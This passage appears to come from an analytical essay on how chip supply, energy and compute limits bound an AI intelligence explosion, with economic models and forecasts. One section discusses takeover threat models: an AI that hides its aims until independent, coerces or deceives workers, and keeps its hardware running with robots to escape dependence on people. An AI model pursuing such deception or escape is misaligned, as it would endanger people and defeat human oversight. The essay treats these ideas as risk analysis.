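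Even a fab with no staff would depend on people elsewhere. Crews weld its pipes, technicians at ASML assemble its lithography machines, and specialists at Zeiss polish the mirrors. Much of what they know isn't written down. An AI could learn some of it from the machines' data and by watching these workers through the sensors that Davidson and Hadshar describe. According to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026), Samsung has built a platform that shares process data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, and hopes to develop it into an AI system that runs the fab. But suppliers may withhold their rarest skills the longest, because sharing everything they know would make them easier to replace.

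*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows mathematically that even if robots could do nearly everything, the economy would always need human workers if unlimited growth required a physical task that no machine could do at any cost. The result assumes that such a task exists, but human bodies are some evidence that a machine could do anything a hand can do.

Binder replies that a few leftover tasks would delay the explosion only slightly. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument works for driving or carrying, but less well for polishing EUV mirrors, since a freed lorry driver can't take over from a Zeiss optician. If polishing were the leftover task, the number of opticians would limit the growth of chip supply until an AI learned the trade or found another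 way to make mirrors.

### Materials and processes that labour can't speed up

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop the early doublings. Mining is about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as they do now. Oil is a bigger problem, because by the time the economy had quadrupled, it would have used up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two. At larger scales, particular elements run short. Generating 100,000 gigawatts with Binder's thin solar panels would take more caesium than known reserves contain, although other designs could do without it.

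Akimitsu's point about gallium also applies to a robot economy, which couldn't make chips that need gallium without a source of the metal, even if mining were cheap on average.

Some processes also take time for physical reasons. Binder lists the hardening of concrete, the curing of furnace linings and the slow improvement of a fab's yield among the delays that unlimited labour can't remove. He assumes that very capable AI could still make many steps about three times as fast, which would cut the time to process an advanced wafer from his figure of 90 days to 30. That is ambitious but not absurd, given the cycle times Rapidus promises.

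By a rough calculation, robots might get a new fab ready in five to 13 months, compared with the year and a half to four years that TSMC takes. This assumes that crews working day and night put up the building in three to six months, install the machines in one to three, and then need only one test run of one to four months. It also assumes that the machines have been delivered by the time the building is ready. If the robots also had to build the machines, and before that the equipment that makes the machines' mirrors and lasers, the whole cycle could easily take one to two years. For a delay of that length, the earlier table gives doubling times of about four to 14 months, even with unlimited robots.

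### The energy ceiling

Chip production can't double forever, because the chips need power. Davidson and colleagues worked out the ceiling in early 2025, when AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share to between 10% and 30% would allow a hundredfold increase. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these give

100 × 3,000 = 300,000

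or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits, with collectors in space, would provide about a billion times more, or another nine orders of magnitude.

The ceiling on Earth is physically possible but extreme. AI chips used roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts at the time, so 300,000 times as much would be one to three million gigawatts. Binder's series estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would produce about six million gigawatts, so AI would need panels on between a sixth and a half of that land. Growth since then has also reduced the remaining room for expansion. At the power densities of recent data centres, the accelerators installed by late 2026 would draw around 1% of the world's electricity, about five times the earlier share.

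A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18 doublings, or 18 years at one doubling a year. But Davidson and Hadshar expect production to get faster with experience, and in the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of output. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every third doubling, all 18 would take about six years. If slow processes kept the doubling time from falling below six months, the total would be ten and a half years.

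### Molecular manufacturing

Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that bypasses fabs with custom proteins relies on molecular manufacturing, which means building objects by placing molecules exactly where the design requires. The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in *Nanosystems* (1992). Living cells do something similar when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky described the protein route as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because it might find a better route.

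Davidson and Hadshar also expect this technology, but only after robot factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, as living things show. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use flies and rats, rather than bacteria, as rough guides to how fast robots could ever multiply, because bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested breeding fly-like biological robots and merging them into larger ones that would build ordinary factories without worldwide supply chains.

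The best-known objection came from the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. He argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms in such a small space, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as silicon or steel. This is a serious problem for making chips, though an AI could first use proteins to build tougher tools that work without water, as Drexler proposed. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be.

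The timing depends mainly on how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky expects very few, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out most of the answers from known physics. Experience in fabs is some evidence against this, since engineers there know the physics well and still need many test wafers. But an experiment on molecules can take seconds, while a wafer takes months. Binder points out that nanotechnology would still have to store and transmit energy, so each doubling would probably take weeks, or several days if it did everything locally.

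Nobody has shown how molecular manufacturing could get from designed proteins to a working processor. If it could, the time it takes to build a fab would no longer matter, but an AI capable of working out how would first have to become that capable on ordinary chips.

### Could AI keep its hardware without people?

Until machines can do all this work, people will have to keep AI hardware running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, and faulty GPU memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, although some probably worked again after a restart or repair. In 2025 the largest cloud companies spread the cost of most servers over five or six years. This period reflects both how long chips last and how soon newer ones make them uneconomic. The four-year-old H100 was still in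 great demand in 2026.

The chips would therefore last many years. A site with 350,000 accelerators that lost 9% of them each year would still have about 136,000 after ten years. If an AI needed only 10,000 to keep running, it would have enough for nearly 38 years. If the site lost 20% a year because chips wore out and nobody replaced the parts around them, the AI would have enough for 16 years.

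Power and cooling would fail much sooner. Backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two. Gas turbines need a steady supply of gas and regular maintenance, and a grid needs operators and repair crews. Even fully staffed sites such as Abilene have had long outages.

Some people find this dependence reassuring, because an AI that harmed the people who run power stations and fabs would soon destroy itself. A clever AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid conflict with them. Hanson's argument about self-sufficiency supports this view, because an AI depends on a whole economy, not just the staff of one data centre.

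Others think the protection is weak or temporary. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that hides its aims and cooperates until it no longer needs anyone. An AI could need people's work without needing them to be free, and might get that work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human labour, which would give it practice at managing people. An AI whose goal didn't depend on its own survival might not care that its hardware would fail without people. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

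The dependence would end when machines could replace themselves faster than they wore out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as

P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

Here r is the basic rate at which each robot produces new ones, δ is the share of robots that wear out each year, a is the number of robots, and K measures how much easier production becomes as that number grows. The robot population grows by itself if P is above one and shrinks if P is below one. Suppose robots last five years on average (δ = 0.2) and each produces a tenth of a new robot a year (r = 0.1). A small population would then die out, but if K were 0.1 per million robots, a population of more than about seven million would keep growing. These inputs are invented, but they show why a robot population that would die out when small might sustain itself once it is large enough.

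An AI wouldn't have to replace the whole chip industry at once. At first, it would only have to keep the chips it already had supplied with power and cooling, which might take thousands of capable robots instead of millions. If it could run one large data centre and a power plant with its own fuel supply, it might have decades before it ran out of working chips, and it could use that time to build the rest of the supply chain. When it began making chips, it could make older designs, which take fewer steps and no EUV machines, if it accepted slower thinking or used more of them.

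## Can AI keep improving on the chips it already has?

An AI that can't get new chips can still look for better ways to use the old ones, a process called the software loop. By 2026, AI was already doing part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and engineering that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Delays in making and installing chips would matter much less if software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether research can keep speeding up while the number of chips stays the same.

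### The sceptic's case

AI research depends on experiments, which need compute. A million AI researchers could waste less compute by choosing better experiments. But once they had cut out the waste, the number of chips would limit how many experiments they could run. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

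The growing difficulty of finding new ideas might not be enough to stop the loop. In software, as in chip design, the loop accelerates if each doubling of the total research ever done brings more than one doubling of performance. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of performance per doubling of research. In two of the fields, the 90% range also includes values below one.

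Those estimates come from years in which compute grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also calculated the return with compute as about two thirds of the research input. If the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed, only the remaining third of the input grows, and the return falls to about a third of its value, well below one.

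### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is researchers' work, whether people or AIs do it. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to researchers, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Let today's values of Y, K and L all be 1, and let α be 0.5. If compute stays at 1 while research work grows, the formula becomes

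Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With an unlimited number of researchers, only the first 0.5 is left in the brackets, so the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), or α^(1/ρ) in general. This ceiling is 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 (0.5^(−5)) and just under six times if ρ is −0.4 (0.5^(−2.5)).

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). There is a ceiling whenever σ is below one. The table shows how fast progress would be, compared with today, if research work grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

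| ρ | σ | 10 times the research work | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | None |

These figures don't yet account for ideas getting harder to find, which would slow the pace over time. The ceiling also rises in proportion to K, so a company that doubled its compute would double its maximum speed. So if ρ is clearly negative, the supply of new chips eventually limits the software loop, as it does the other two loops.

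Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software explosion. It started from an estimate that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, it concluded, an explosion would stop before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

### Ways around the ceiling

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about two to 100 times today's pace, but he thinks the true value for AI research is closer to zero. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero,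 perhaps because companies reorganise their work to use whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. Reorganising would help only if research could be done with much less compute, so most of his other replies are about ways to do that.

One reply is that the researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous, while the economists' figures only cover adding more workers. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. If they are right, talent within the human range is enough to reach the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4. But this is a guess by eight people, and a company's best researchers may also get more compute than their colleagues, which would make talent look more valuable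 than it is with a fixed amount of compute.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many models of a given ability. This argument fails if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as a full training run. Better algorithms make the test model and the full model more capable by the same factor, but a company that keeps using all its chips for training can still run only as many such tests as before. Chan and colleagues make the same point, and add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

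Davidson uses historical evidence to argue that near-frontier experiments aren't the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough compute to run fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and they didn't. This is probably his strongest argument, but the number of AI researchers grew enormously over the same decade, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

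He also points to routes to improvement that need little compute. Engineers can improve the software that gives a model tools and memory, or have the model generate its own training data. The CES formula assumes that research is limited by whichever input is scarcest, but an AI needs only one route to work to keep improving.

Some of these routes allow only limited improvement, however. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient. They also describe a two-part process in which AI can improve only one part. The other part soon limits the whole process, as in a chip project. Progress would speed up briefly and then stop, unless AI learned to improve the other part too.

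Self-generated data works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that demonstrated improvement was stronger where checking was more reliable. Some AI research tasks can be checked quickly, such as making a program run faster, but judging a new architecture may take an expensive training run.

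Davidson's last reply is that the ceilings are too low to be believable. If a company had trillions of superintelligent researchers at work, he finds it implausible that progress would speed up by less than 10 times, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up by less than 30 times. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Chan and colleagues support a similar intuition with the reverse case, expecting progress to slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast. But such a slowdown is compatible with a low ceiling. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the research work would cut progress to about a quarter of today's pace, while ten times the work would make it only 2.4 times as fast.

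### What 10 to 40% refers to

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware, so the same chips would have to do the work of at least 100,000 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, and another, which covers more kinds of improvement, of ten times. At those rates, a 100,000-fold increase would take between five and ten and a half years.

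This definition is demanding. A 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year would not count as an explosion in Davidson's forecast, although it would equal three to six years of ordinary progress. His estimate is also lower than his earlier work might suggest. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumed that ρ was zero, which he now thinks is probably a bit too high.

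He argues that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until research work has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would matter only late in an explosion. The table suggests it would matter somewhat sooner, because progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0 when research work has grown 1,000-fold.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how the companies changed the amount of research compute per employee as the price of compute changed relative to wages:

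ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. If compute were a poor substitute for researchers, that share would have fallen. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. At that value, a 10% fall in the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about 31% more of it per employee. A fixed supply of chips would then not put a ceiling on AI progress, because more research labor could make up for the lack of compute.

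Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They estimated the number of these experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used for training. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with researchers. The new estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

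The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. The companies' spending was the same in both cases, so the answer depends on whether researchers need raw compute or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu have somewhat better data for the version with raw compute. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

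Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below one, software progress on fixed chips can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second analysis is supposed to be about the number of near-frontier experiments, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

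The other inputs are also rough. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity of 2.58 fell to 0.89. Because that is just below one, it implies there would be a ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace, though they describe the result as similar to the others. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because every check used the same fixed ratio or a similar one.

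### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

Much of the disagreement depends on how much a company can learn from small models, which Josephson calls a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If a result from a model a thousandth of the size holds for the full one, a fixed stock of chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Researchers can already use small models to predict some results for large ones, because a model's errors fall in a regular pattern as its training compute grows. But that pattern describes one method at different sizes, and a new method may follow a different one.

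Researchers who tested the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, only on tiny models might have missed most of its value, because it gives large gains over older designs when training compute is high but fairly small gains when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that finds algorithmic progress of about 2.5x a year at frontier scale, compared with about 1.5x at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that a handful of such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured progress in software, and better data for much of the rest.

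This would weaken Davidson's argument from history, since algorithms may have kept improving because training runs kept growing. In an extreme version, which Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are surely not this rigid. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that suit those chips.

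### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Another approach is to measure how much each new model speeds up the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues did this with the same model they use for revenue that buys more compute, but left out the money. Progress then accelerates by itself if

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

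They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit more than Opus 4.7. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, which means that algorithms ten times as efficient would add about 15 units to the score. The condition is therefore

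1 × research gain per unit × 6.5 > 1

so each unit of capability has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At that point, a model that is one unit better leads to about 15% more research, which makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which makes the next model about one unit better still.

The observed productivity gain is about 9% per unit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 units, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per unit. A gain of 15% per unit would have made them about nine times as productive.

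Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies to people's own tasks, and research needs compute too, so the gain for research as a whole is smaller. But the gain per unit has been rising, so the average understates recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight units, it would be 19% per unit, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the company evidently found the newer models much more useful.

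The threshold is uncertain. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times, while research inputs have tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also have grown much faster than threefold since AI agents began doing so much of the coding, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore supports, by a narrow margin, the view that software progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026.

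Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it might not stay above it. As the number of AI researchers grows while compute stays fixed, each further unit of capability could add less to research, for the reason the CES formula describes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that separates progress in doing the same research with less compute from progress in taking over tasks that only people could do before. It notes that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck, but leaves that for future research.

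### What researchers say, and what they could test

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, better judgement would save a lot of compute, because a company could skip most of the experiments that fail.

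Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers know the latest systems better, but they also chose to work there, and their employers depend on investors who hope for rapid progress. One former employee of a leading lab said people there had heard many arguments for why progress would stop and had seen them turn out wrong.

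The 25 interviewees weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of those who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. Interviewees who mentioned compute also didn't necessarily consider it the main obstacle. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports earlier interviews in which researchers had to imagine that AI could do all the thinking. Most then named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so adding many new researchers wouldn't speed it up enormously.

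A company could learn more from an experiment than from interviews by randomly giving some teams extra researchers, others extra compute and others both, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems as the researchers because they cost less than people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

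METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated how much it costs for people to speed up AI training. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and put the human labour for each further 1% cut in training time at very roughly $2,500. At that price, halving the training time would take about 69 improvements and cost about $170,000, or more if the later ones were harder to find. METR proposes to compare this with what AI agents achieve for the same money, including the cost of compute for their thinking and experiments, and to find the budget above which people are better value. It has reported only preliminary runs with agents. Because the contest uses a small model, even an easy win by an agent wouldn't show how well its discoveries work on large ones.

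### Hardware overhang

Even if compute eventually limits software progress, existing chips could allow a large first jump. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. *Computing Overhang* describes a closely related idea, that a new algorithm may use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did. In both cases the AI can run more copies of itself, or faster ones, without waiting for new chips.

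Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked how much spare hardware there would be when human-level AI arrived. If hardware is the limit, the first such AI will barely fit on the largest computer anyone can afford, and its growth will depend on new machines. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving while researchers develop it. Suppose the largest computer can already run one copy, the power of the largest computer doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years later. The largest computer could then run 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies on the first day. Sandberg concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the argument, that an early intelligence explosion would start gradually and a late one would be sudden.

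AI companies in 2026 look more like the early case, because they build their best models on nearly the largest clusters available. But training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained its first expert AI researcher can run a great many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day:

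10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of two million to 200 million. An algorithm that did the same work with half the compute would raise the number to 40 million, or let 20 million work twice as fast.

Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 human researchers, so 20 million AI researchers would be 10,000 times as many. Suppose also that experiments kept all the compute they had before. The CES formula then gives the following effects on progress.

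| ρ | Pace with 20 million AI researchers | Pace with 40 million | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 141× | 41% |
| −0.2 | 15× | 17× | 10% |
| −0.4 | 5.3× | 5.4× | 2% |

The first jump is large in every row. After that, better algorithms barely speed up research unless ρ is close to zero, because there are already far more researchers than the experiments can keep busy.

Even the first jump might be smaller than this. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second team adds little if it repeats the first team's work. In 2010, Sandberg similarly doubted that 10,000 people could achieve more in one year than 1,000 people could in ten. Running fewer copies faster would avoid some of the repetition, but each experiment would still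 take as long.

Running the AI researchers would also use chips that their experiments need. OpenAI could free some compute by turning away customers, but if half of the compute for experiments went to running researchers instead, the ceiling on progress at a ρ of −0.2 would fall from 32 times today's pace to 16 times. With 20 million AI researchers and the same ρ, doubling their number would make progress about 10% faster, while doubling the compute for experiments would make it about 80% faster.

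## How fast an intelligence explosion could go once hardware delays are counted

If AI took over AI research completely, better software could follow within months, but AI-designed accelerators would take about two years to arrive in large numbers. Until then, data centres would install chips that people had ordered earlier. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much software can improve in those two years, and on how quickly AI can then accelerate chip design and production.

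### The delays on one calendar

Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in January 2027, a date chosen only for illustration. The last column assumes that the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for quarterly chip sales since 2024.

| Time after automation | What has started running | When companies ordered it | World's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
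| 3 months (April 2027) | Accelerators that were finished or nearly finished in January | 2026 or earlier | 1.3× |
| 12 months (January 2028) | More accelerators of existing designs, mostly from existing fabs | Mostly 2026 | 2.5× |
| 24 months (January 2029) | The first large batches of AI-designed accelerators, some new data centres, and chips from fabs that TSMC planned in 2025 and 2026 | Accelerators in 2027, most of the fabs earlier | 6.3× |
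| 48 months (January 2031) | Chips from upgraded fabs and from the quickest of the new ones | Mostly 2027 or later | 39× |

A wafer that enters a fab in January becomes a finished accelerator in six or seven months, and installing it takes a few weeks to three months. If the AI changed the fabs' orders on the first day, the change would not affect the number of running chips until between August and October. Between half and three quarters of the compute added in 2027 would come from wafers started in 2026.

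A new design would take longer. If the AI finished designing a better accelerator on the first day and production followed Jalapeño's schedule, the first chips would go into use in February 2028 and large numbers would arrive around the beginning of 2029.

The four-year figure is the least certain. Spending on chips and data centres would have to rise from about $1 trillion a year to over $8 trillion, which probably could happen only if AI had already made the economy much larger. Electricity could also run short, because a company that ordered a large gas turbine in January 2027 would get it in about 2032.

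Software could change far more in the same time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, eight times that pace would make them nine times as efficient in three months and about 6,600 times as efficient in a year. This assumes that a lack of compute for experiments doesn't slow progress. At the low end of the range, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year, and hardware would account for about three in ten doublings of effective compute.

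Demand for compute can also outgrow supply within months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If agents started with 1% of a laboratory's compute and doubled their use every month, they would need all of it in under seven months, while the world's stock of compute would grow by about two thirds.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

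Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combined software, chips and spending in one model. It estimates how long AI would take to get from being able to automate 20% of the economy's mental work to being able to automate all of it. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three factors, and each of them grows:

software efficiency × computing performance per dollar × dollars spent

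Davidson guessed that AI able to do all mental work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of it, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A more detailed calculation gave 12 years, which fell to five when AI took over a growing share of software and chip research. When Davidson varied all the assumptions, the median was about three years, with a tenth of simulations taking less than ten months and a tenth taking more than 12 years.

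He expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals to AI far beyond them, to take less than a year. AI that matched professionals would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold, and he estimated that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

The model ignored the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to use. A reader commenting on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* noted that the model also assumed a fixed rollout time for new hardware, one year by default. The reader thought an advanced AI would work hard to shorten that time. But one year was already optimistic for a new chip design, since the Jalapeño chip needs about two years to reach large numbers.

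Davidson's assumptions about hardware have proved more accurate than his assumptions about software. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he was fairly close on spending and on chips' performance per dollar, but algorithms improved much faster than he had assumed.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much hardware the AI would have. He expected the world's compute to grow about 2.25 times a year, because each year chips would get 1.35 times better and factories would make 1.65 times as many. The leading company's compute would grow 3.4 times a year because its share of the total would also increase.

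Dean expected AI-designed chips to help little in 2027, even with research automated during that year. They would raise the average new chip's performance for its size from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, mostly through chips specialised for running models.

The hardware forecast has been slightly too low so far. Dean predicted a total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chip designers had sold about 20 million. He predicted 40 million by the end of 2026, while the recent rate of growth would bring the total to 45–50 million. AI itself has progressed more slowly than in the scenario. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's group put the pace at about 65% of what it had predicted, and it raised the figure to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since chip sales exceeded Dean's forecast, a chip shortage can hardly explain the slower progress.

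Dean also thought wafers would run short after 2027, so the number of chips made would grow by a factor of only 1.25 a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the world's compute in January 2031 would be about 17 times its January 2027 level, instead of 39 times. TSMC's nearly twenty construction projects make such a sharp slowdown less likely.

Kokotajlo's group has revised its forecasts in both directions. Early in 2026 it expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group began to account for the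 time it takes to retrain a model with better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

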